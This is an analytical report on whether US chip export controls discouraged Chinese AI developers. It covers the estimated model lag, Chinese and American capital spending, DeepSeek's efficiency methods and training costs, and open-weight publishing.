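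Another method estimates the lag by dividing the difference in scores by the rate at which frontier scores rise. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released ten days later, a score of 152.0. If the American frontier rises by 15 points a year, the 7.4-point difference is a lag of about six months. But the intervals around the two scores run from 141.0 to 147.2 and from 148.8 to 157.2. The lag is little more than one month if measured between their closest ends, and thirteen months between their furthest. Those are extreme cases, but they show that a change of a month or two between one pair of models and the next is weak evidence that the lag has changed.

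The most common recent estimate puts Chinese models about six months behind American ones. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports that across dozens of tests China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ServerNews gives the same number, citing IFP, and the Hindustan Times says "around six months". These estimates are probably not independent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a second-hand summary on a financial news site, reports that IFP based its analysis on Epoch AI's index. The others may well have taken the number from IFP.

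Results differ widely between tests. On Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan reports the gap as 2.7%, but a percentage means little on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had trailed by only 5 points, nearly an even split in users' preferences, so by this measure Chinese models had fallen further behind.

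Chinese developers find it harder to match American models at hacking than at giving answers people like. A joint American and British assessment, which Heffernan also summarises, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American frontier models on cyber tasks. When K3 was released in July 2026, many saw it as a major step towards closing the gap.

### What can distort the lag

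People often confuse China's lag behind the United States with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. TheWhiteBox, a technology newsletter, discusses a chart that shows open-weight models about four months behind. Readers take this as a figure for China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But the open-weight category includes American models and excludes closed Chinese ones. The open-weight lag would therefore overstate China's lag if a Chinese company's best model were closed, and understate it if an American company published the strongest open-weight model.

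Comparing release dates can also understate the lag. If American companies hold a model back for three months and Chinese ones publish immediately, a measured lag of six months is really nine. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening because the US has many models" that companies have not released, as quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. But when Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long."

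The measured lag will also be too short if Chinese developers tune their models to the tests more than American developers do. By the time a follower trains its model, the leading benchmarks are public and the follower knows which scores it has to match. It can collect similar questions, or train on a stronger model's answers to them, which raises its scores more than its ability to do unfamiliar work. With the frontier moving 15 points a year, three points gained this way would cut the measured lag by more than two months. Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks are consistent with such tuning, but equally consistent with a real weakness in that field.

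### Why hasn't the lag grown with the gap?

The compute gap can also be measured in months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A developer growing at the same rate with a fifth of OpenAI's compute would be 14 months behind it in compute, and one with a sixteenth would be two years behind. Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, and 80,000 Hours says they are still that far behind almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. If American companies' growing share of the world's chips were decisive, the lag should have grown.

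Part of the puzzle comes from comparing national totals, since no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold national lead to produce a lag of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. OpenAI, for example, used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. This argument applies less to IFP's sixteenfold ratio, which already concerns training.

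IFP's explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Heffernan, IFP calculated that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by distilling American models. The estimate depends on how one converts compute into capability, and Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains.

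The lag may also take time to reflect a loss of compute. Developers trained the models of 2026 on chips they had obtained or rented before Washington restricted overseas rental in November. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's major releases could slow from every six months to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas compute. Analysts cited in the article expect the lag to widen in the near term.

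The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier advances 8 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 4 points. If the frontier speeds up to 15 points a year, the same lag is 7.5 points, and the follower must nearly double its own rate of progress to stay six months behind.

That faster progress need not come from greater effort. A Chinese developer that learned more from the outputs of American models could do less original work and still stay six months behind, like the follower that copies in Aghion and colleagues' model. However, gathering those outputs and training on them also takes money and engineers. The lag would also shorten, even with no change in China, if American developers slowed down or took longer to release their models.

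## Did Chinese AI developers spend less or drop out?

China's largest technology companies have spent far more on AI since the controls began, and since 2024 their budgets have grown faster than those of American companies. Some start-ups stopped training large models, but others entered the field after the first rule. Engineers at several start-ups say a shortage of chips has slowed their research.

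### Spending against the American total

The most widely available measure of effort is capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It is a rough measure that leaves out salaries and most rented compute. Tencent's figure also includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

Low Chinese spending in 2023, the year after the first rule, is weak evidence of discouragement, because the AI boom had not yet raised American spending either. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts total capital spending by the large American cloud companies at $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. Chinese budgets were much smaller. GZERO Media's *China spends big on AI* reports that AI capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu doubled to about $7 billion in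 the first half of 2024, which implies about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2023.

The brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated that in 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent 80 billion yuan and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spent 100 billion combined, or about $25 billion for all four, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. The later Chinese figures below come from the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), and the American ones come from Vanguard.

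| Year | Chinese companies ($ billion) | American companies ($ billion) | Chinese spending as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 (estimate) | 241 | 10% |
| 2025 | 65 | 416 | 16% |
| 2026 | 140 to 165 (forecast) | 777 (partly forecast) | 18% to 21% |

The investment bank Jefferies reached a similar figure for the year to mid-2025. *China catching up with US in AI spending, Jefferies says* reports that four Chinese companies spent $45 billion, about 15% of the $291 billion spent by the top American companies. The analysts did not all count the same companies, so the shares are approximate.

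The gap between American and Chinese spending grew from about $216 billion in 2024 to more than $600 billion in 2026. But Chinese spending rose about sixfold in those two years and American spending about threefold, so the ratio of Chinese to American spending rose. If the compute gap had discouraged Chinese developers, that ratio should have fallen.

2024 is an imperfect baseline because it came after the stricter rule of October 2023. The rule may already have reduced Chinese spending, in which case part of the later growth was a recovery. Chinese companies also seem to have been responding to the same boom as everyone else. In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that the top Chinese internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15% to 20% of the American level. Expected spending then roughly doubled in both countries, so the ratio hardly changed.

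The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese developers pay 60% more than American developers for the same compute. At that price, spending 16% as much as the Americans would buy only 10% as much compute.

### Planned and actual spending

The 2026 forecast depends heavily on ByteDance, a private company whose plans reach the public mainly through unnamed sources. In December 2025 it reportedly planned to spend $23 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025). By May it had raised that plan by at least 25%, with a larger share for Chinese chips, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). By September it was considering spending as much as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest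 in 2026* (2026). 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026) relays a report that the company's AI investment could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan, so the larger plans have some funding. But if Moody's assumed the full $70 billion and ByteDance spends only $30 billion, the Chinese total would fall to between $100 billion and $125 billion. As a share of American spending, that would be no higher than in 2025.

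American plans are firmer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, by which time they had spent over $515 billion.

Listed Chinese companies report actual spending, not just plans. The table gives their latest results in billions of yuan. The 2025 column is calculated from those results and the reported growth rates.

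| Company | Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | July to September | 32 | 50 |
| Tencent | July to September | 13 | 81 |
| Baidu | April to June | about 4 | 11 |

Alibaba and Tencent together spent about three times as much in the September quarter of 2026 as a year before. Over the same period, the four American companies' spending rose from $113 billion to $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The two Chinese companies' spending therefore rose from about 6% of the American total to nearly 10%. This supports the rising share in the annual figures, even with ByteDance excluded.

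Tencent accounts for most of the jump. Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) reports that its spending rose by 527% year on year, but from an unusually low base. Tencent spent 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, well under its average of about 20 billion a quarter for that year. The company said then that chip shortages were limiting its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The later increase suggests that Tencent had spent less because it couldn't get enough chips, not because it was discouraged.

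The latest quarters may exaggerate the trend. Tencent's management said its payments in the second and third quarters of 2026 were abnormally high because the company was paying in advance under long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. Alibaba attributed its rise partly to more expensive chip components, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Memory costs were one reason for ByteDance's increase in May.

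This spending is straining the companies' finances. Alibaba's profit fell by 76% in the June quarter while its capital spending rose by 75%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, was minus 34 billion yuan in the September quarter. Tencent's was minus 69 billion yuan, though The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) notes that it would have been positive without the advance payments. Amazon, Google and Meta also had negative free cash flow that quarter, so the problem is not unique to Chinese companies. But Moody's stresses that the Chinese companies have smaller revenues and less room to borrow, so spending the same amount is harder for them.

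### Who joined and who left

ByteDance built most of its AI business after the first controls. Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes how a few dozen employees began building a chatbot in a converted Shanghai warehouse in the summer of 2023. The chatbot, Doubao, became China's most popular AI app, with about 336 million monthly users. DeepSeek overtook Doubao in daily users almost overnight after releasing its R1 model in January 2025. A month later, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, to lead its model team, which has since grown to about 2,000 people.

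In this case, the effort was a response to a Chinese rival that faced the same higher costs. One former Doubao employee called the episode a warning that the underlying model matters more than a polished product. If ByteDance's managers agreed, the company had reason to train better models even though it mainly wanted to win app users.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are newcomers, both founded in 2023. DeepSeek is now developing a data centre of about 1 gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Ekonomim's Turkish report *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. The report puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at about 160 billion yuan and describes preliminary talks about 5 to 6 gigawatts for ByteDance. These are plans, and much of the cost would fall on whoever builds and equips the sites, but DeepSeek would be unlikely to need a gigawatt if it had settled for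 a modest role.

Others dropped out. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models around the beginning of 2025 and turned to business applications, and Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Lee's reasons were mainly commercial, since the largest models cost more than a start-up could hope to earn back. More expensive chips make that cost harder to recover, but a small company competing with Alibaba and ByteDance would have found it difficult anyway.

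The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the controls had discouraged many Chinese companies from pursuing cutting-edge AI, according to GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*. This is the most direct claim of discouragement in the press, and it is plausible for companies that never had much money. But GovCon Wire's summary names no company that withdrew, and the developers it mentions, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, all carried on.

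The developers that stayed have reported rising losses. The Alibaba division that combines its model laboratory with its Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, on revenue of 4.4 billion. The loss was three times as large as a year earlier. Alibaba attributed this to investment in AI capability and the cost of running the Qwen app. A company can stop such losses fairly quickly if it no longer thinks competing is worthwhile.

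### What insiders said

Tang Jie warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. At the same event, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years.

In the lottery contest, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning spends less but stays in, while in the all-pay auction a laggard with the same costs usually stays out. Chinese developers behaved more like the laggard in the lottery. Zhipu kept training new models after Tang's warning, and by June Tang was more optimistic than Elon Musk about how soon a Chinese company would catch up. Executives do have reasons to warn of a widening gap when they want chips or subsidies and to sound confident when they want investors.

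Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said in November 2026 that research, especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of a lack of compute, according to the Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. In October it apologised for limiting use of the updated K3.1 Pro.

A company that turns away paying customers has more demand than its chips can serve. This shortage may slow progress as much as a loss of effort would, but the remedy for Moonshot is more chips, which a discouraged developer would see no reason to buy.

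### One race or several?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, offered another interpretation in testimony to a US House committee in April. He argued that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care less about reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work) than about "running several different AI races". These races are to make models cheaper to run, get people and businesses to use them, and put AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

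If he is right, slower progress at the frontier could reflect a different goal. Part of his evidence supports this. He cites China's 2017 national AI plan as an example of the focus on applying AI across the economy, and that plan predates the chip controls by five years. Robotics also suits a country with China's factories and electronics suppliers. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

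But Chan also says that Chinese laboratories focus on efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they lack chips and capital. To the extent that these shortages made them change direction, they were discouraged from one contest and moved to another, like the weaker players in the Colonel Blotto experiments. If chips became plentiful, a developer that changed course for lack of them would probably put much more into frontier training, while one that prefers robotics or cheap apps would not.

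How developers divide their chips gives some indication of whether they have pulled back. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving compute to training. A company mainly interested in winning users would have done the opposite. When Tencent was short of chips in 2025, it gave its own AI work priority over cloud customers, although that work included running products as well as training models.

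Capital spending is less informative here, because the same data centre can train a model or run an app. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the infrastructure his company is building is mainly for launching AI businesses and can later be used to train new generations of models. So some of the growth in Chinese budgets is spending to compete for users. American budgets are ambiguous in the same way.

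Chan's account fits Beijing's priorities better than it fits the behavior of China's best-known developers. He notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching artificial general intelligence, and both have kept training large models.

### Platforms, start-ups and application firms

The large platforms fit escalation best. They can pay for chips out of other businesses, and each is under pressure to keep up with Chinese rivals. The first clear sign of a retreat came in November 2026, when Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in compute policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term compute targets and total investment. He still expected its spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Because fewer chips are available to buy or rent, a lower target may reflect limited supply more than weaker demand from Alibaba.

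Among start-ups, access to money seems to separate those that stayed from those that left. Analysts at the bank Nomura expect the November rule to widen that division. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* reports their view that independent laboratories, perhaps with the exception of DeepSeek, could struggle to secure advanced Nvidia chips for their next models, while Alibaba and ByteDance have existing chips and more money. If discouragement does appear in China, it will probably appear first among start-ups that decide the next training run isn't worth the cost.

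Application firms had less to lose by not training frontier models, because they can build good products on the models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish for free. They may still buy a lot of compute. RedNote, a social media company, plans a 600-megawatt AI data centre in Ulanqab, budgeted at about 15 billion yuan, excluding chips. Such spending could keep China's total spending rising even while fewer developers compete at the frontier.

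## Did the shortage of chips cause DeepSeek's efficiency gains?

The shortage of chips explains some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains, but probably not the largest ones. DeepSeek's engineers worked around a weakness in the chips that American rules let them buy, and they say regulation kept their training cluster small. But the methods that produced the largest gains improve efficiency on any chip, and they build on research from before October 2022.

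DeepSeek is an important case for critics of the controls. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that Chinese companies had to find workarounds, and that their progress now depends less on the number of chips.

### What each method saves

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits a token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token. If the router kept choosing the same experts, the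 chips holding the others would sit idle, so DeepSeek lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the model's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion. This is a huge saving in arithmetic, but the H800 had lost hardly any of the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. Its links to other chips were slower, and mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3 need more link speed because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. The mixture-of-experts design suits a company with few chips or a tight budget, whatever the reason. Google researchers had already used it to build a large model, GShard, before the controls.

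DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing what the chip stores about earlier tokens. In the attention step, a model compares the current token with earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. A model makes many such comparisons in parallel, and traditionally each has its own keys and values. DeepSeek's method compresses all of a token's keys and values into one short list, stores only that list, and reconstructs the keys and values when needed.

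Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on chips that typically have 80. The controls did not create this memory shortage. Nvidia had not reduced the H800's memory, and DeepSeek introduced its method for shrinking the cache in V2 in May 2024, seven months before Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory.

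V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers need and in theory doubles the speed, but it increases rounding errors. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so if one number in a large grid is far bigger than the rest, scaling the grid to fit it loses the detail in the small ones. DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups, so an outlier affects only its own group. DeepSeek also moves running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, because a test without this step produced errors of nearly 2%. In trials on smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its value under 16-bit training.

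Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues say no large open model had used it before V3. A shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a reason to risk using it. The H800 did 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the chip's restrictions gave DeepSeek no further reason to use 8-bit training.

### Working around the H800's links

Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism during training because of the H800's limited NVLink speed. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's cluster consisted of servers with eight H800s each. Chips within a server exchanged data over NVLink, while data traveled between servers over InfiniBand, a slower network. Nvidia had slowed the H800's NVLink from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with the 2022 rule.

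Without special measures, sending tokens to their experts would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule feeds batches of text into the model from both ends, so that a chip can compute on one batch while it transfers data for another. Hiding the communication completely could at most double the training speed. DeepSeek also limited the router to experts on at most four servers, so each token crossed the slow network between servers at most four times instead of eight. NVLink then passed it on to other chips in the same server.

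The link-speed rule explains the decision to avoid tensor parallelism much better than it explains the other measures, although the engineers present them all as adaptations to the H800. The last two measures hide or reduce traffic that runs mainly between servers, over a network that the H800 redesign did not slow, so an engineer with H100s would have wanted them too.

### Sparse attention and V4

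DeepSeek's later methods mainly reduce the computation needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, every token is compared with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention, in which a small, fast network selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter and the full attention step processes only those.

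V4 compresses the text as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one type of layer that merges each short run of tokens into a single entry and then selects among the entries. With runs of four tokens, a million-token text would shrink to 250,000 entries before selection. Another type merges much longer runs and reads every entry. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs 27% of the arithmetic that V3.2 needs to produce each new token, and 10% of the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses the text further and presents lower running costs as one of its main benefits.

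Other Chinese developers have contributed different methods. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a way of updating parameters that helps a model learn faster per step. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in late 2024, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, adapted it to large language models a few months later. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces most of its attention layers with ones whose memory stays the same size however long the text is.

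Every developer needs more memory and computing power to process longer texts, but the controls made this harder in China. They limited the number of chips available to serve users and, from December 2024, the supply of fast memory for Chinese-made processors. A small cache is especially useful on those processors. DeepSeek tested V4's communication software on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

### What the $5.6 million covers

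DeepSeek breaks down V3's training time as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches it to respond usefully | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total equals about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the $5.6 million is the rental value of one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of serving users, and the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. Buying the cluster would have cost far more. At the H100's original retail price of $44,000, which Blablová and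 Rahman cite, 2,048 chips would cost $90 million, before servers and networking.

Some simple arithmetic shows that the number of chip-hours is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. That rate is ordinary for a well-run cluster, so the claim can be true without any hidden chips.

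The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is three times as much as V3. The smaller V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter less than V3, yet its base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek has therefore used better methods both to train models with less compute and to attempt more capable ones. The attempt at more capable models is a sign of escalation, since a discouraged developer would have little reason to triple the compute in its main training run.

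### Evidence that the shortage mattered

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024, five months before V3, that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for everything, and he had no short-term plans to raise outside money.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is the best evidence that the controls limited the number of chips DeepSeek could use, as well as the type.

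Liang returned to the subject at an investor meeting in 2026. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes minutes in which Liang said the biggest gap with the United States "lies in resources". According to a transcript published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he argued that American companies had not learned to control costs because they did not have to. Nobody has confirmed the recording behind this transcript, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe the comments only as "widely attributed" to him. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments spread, which suggests that they were at least partly genuine. But Liang was seeking investment, so he had good reason to present low costs as a lasting advantage.

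In the lottery contest model from contest theory, more expensive chips reduce the return on efficiency research because the laggard spends less on chips and so has less to save. This result depends on the company cutting its budget when returns fall. Liang describes a company with a fixed goal and more money than it can spend on chips, and such a company might well spend the rest on research.

Research also needs chips, though apparently not always many. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that exploratory work uses few chips and depends mainly on ideas. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available.

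### Evidence that DeepSeek would have done much of it anyway

DeepSeek had more chips than V3's small cluster suggests. High-Flyer had a reserve of 10,000 A100s, presumably bought before those chips needed a licence. At 40% of their peak speed, they could have done the arithmetic for V3's main training run in about a month. They were probably busy with other work, but High-Flyer owned enough computing power to train V3. ChinaTalk also cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. If he was right, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4% of them. According to the leaked minutes, Liang told investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

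The origin of DeepSeek's attention method does not suggest that the controls prompted it either. Asked whether it came from a young researcher's personal interest, Liang said the researcher had studied how attention mechanisms were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. The company started with relevant skills, since many members of High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI, as Liang explained in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

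Other Chinese companies faced the same controls without becoming as efficient. In 2024, when ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices to compete with V2, Liang said the big companies' models cost much more to run than DeepSeek's. If a shortage of chips were enough to produce DeepSeek's methods, several of those companies should have found them around the same time. Alibaba and ByteDance had larger clusters, so they may have felt the shortage less, but in that case DeepSeek's small size would be part of the explanation.

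DeepSeek also seems to have started out behind foreign developers in efficiency. Liang estimated in 2024 that even the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said weaker model design and training doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps, he said. A company in that position has reason to work on efficiency with or without export controls.

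DeepSeek also had bottlenecks other than chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast this work could expand.

### Was DeepSeek ahead of the general trend?

The compute needed for a given result falls every year as researchers everywhere improve their methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a developer could match a year-old model with between about a fifth and just over half of the original compute.

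Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, took about a sixth as many. The trend predicts a sixfold reduction over that period, with a range of 3 to 18. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so its efficiency gain was larger than sixfold, but probably still within the range.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only five months earlier and was trained on a similar amount of text. The trend predicts a reduction of only 1.3 to 2 times over five months. Much of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense design when mixture-of-experts models were already well known, not from a sudden advance by DeepSeek. The most relevant comparison would be with GPT-4o, which DeepSeek says V3 roughly matched, but OpenAI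 has not published GPT-4o's training compute.

These comparisons don't rule out some effect from the shortage, because the range is so wide that DeepSeek could have improved somewhat faster than the trend without standing out. But they don't show a jump that needs a special explanation. They are consistent with a company that was behind the best methods in mid-2024 and had largely caught up by the end of the year.

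### Why efficiency does not close the gap

DeepSeek publishes its methods, often with working code, so an American developer can use them on many more chips. Suppose the leader has five times the laggard's compute and the laggard doubles its efficiency. The effective gap falls to 2.5 to one until the leader adopts the same method, then returns to five to one. Liang acknowledged in 2024 that technology has no real secrets, but said that copying it takes time and money.

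Better hardware can also increase the benefit of a method. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second on chips connected by their InfiniBand network. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips with much faster connections, the limit rises to about 1,200, though they stress that this higher figure is theoretical. American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can buy that system and run DeepSeek's methods on it.

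The leader gains less from methods that compensate for a limitation it doesn't have. A company with full-speed NVLink has little use for a way of training without tensor parallelism. This part of DeepSeek's work therefore narrows the effective gap, but only by recovering some of the performance the H800 lost to its slower NVLink.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier" because a developer needs both. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months, even with the savings described above. V4's main achievement was handling long documents efficiently, yet DeepSeek still restricted them in its chatbot in November 2026.

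But a follower may not need to reach the frontier. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier takes ever more compute, while reaching any given level takes less and less. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level in about 19 months through better methods alone. The range that Ho and colleagues give implies a wait of 12 to 33 months. More chips or distillation would shorten it.

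A fixed level of ability may be good enough for a company that wants to sell cheap AI services. In 2024, DeepSeek's V2 cost about one seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and many customers do not need the best model. It is less satisfactory for DeepSeek, whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence, and it would not satisfy a government that wanted the most capable systems first. It also loses value if rivals' better models change what customers expect.

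## Did the controls push Chinese developers towards open weights?

The chip shortage probably gave China's smaller AI laboratories an extra reason to publish model weights, but it doesn't explain why Chinese companies started doing so. Alibaba was already publishing weights in 2023, when it could still buy Nvidia chips with almost full arithmetic speed. By late 2026 advanced chips were much harder to get, and Alibaba was keeping its best model closed.

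### Who publishes and who doesn't

Alibaba has changed course on open weights several times. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as the company's first major model without open weights. Three more closed models followed within three days around the start of April 2026. In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026). But it launched Qwen4-Max in November without open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

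DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. Other Chinese developers spent the rest of the year trying to match its impact with open models of their own, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026). The table's entries for Baidu, ByteDance and Kuaishou come from that article and may be out of date. The Moonshot entry comes from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and the Zhipu date comes from Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

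| Developer | Leading model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published in November 2026 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Published in August 2026; the earlier GLM-5-Turbo was closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed; smaller versions promised |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | Closed; some older generations published |
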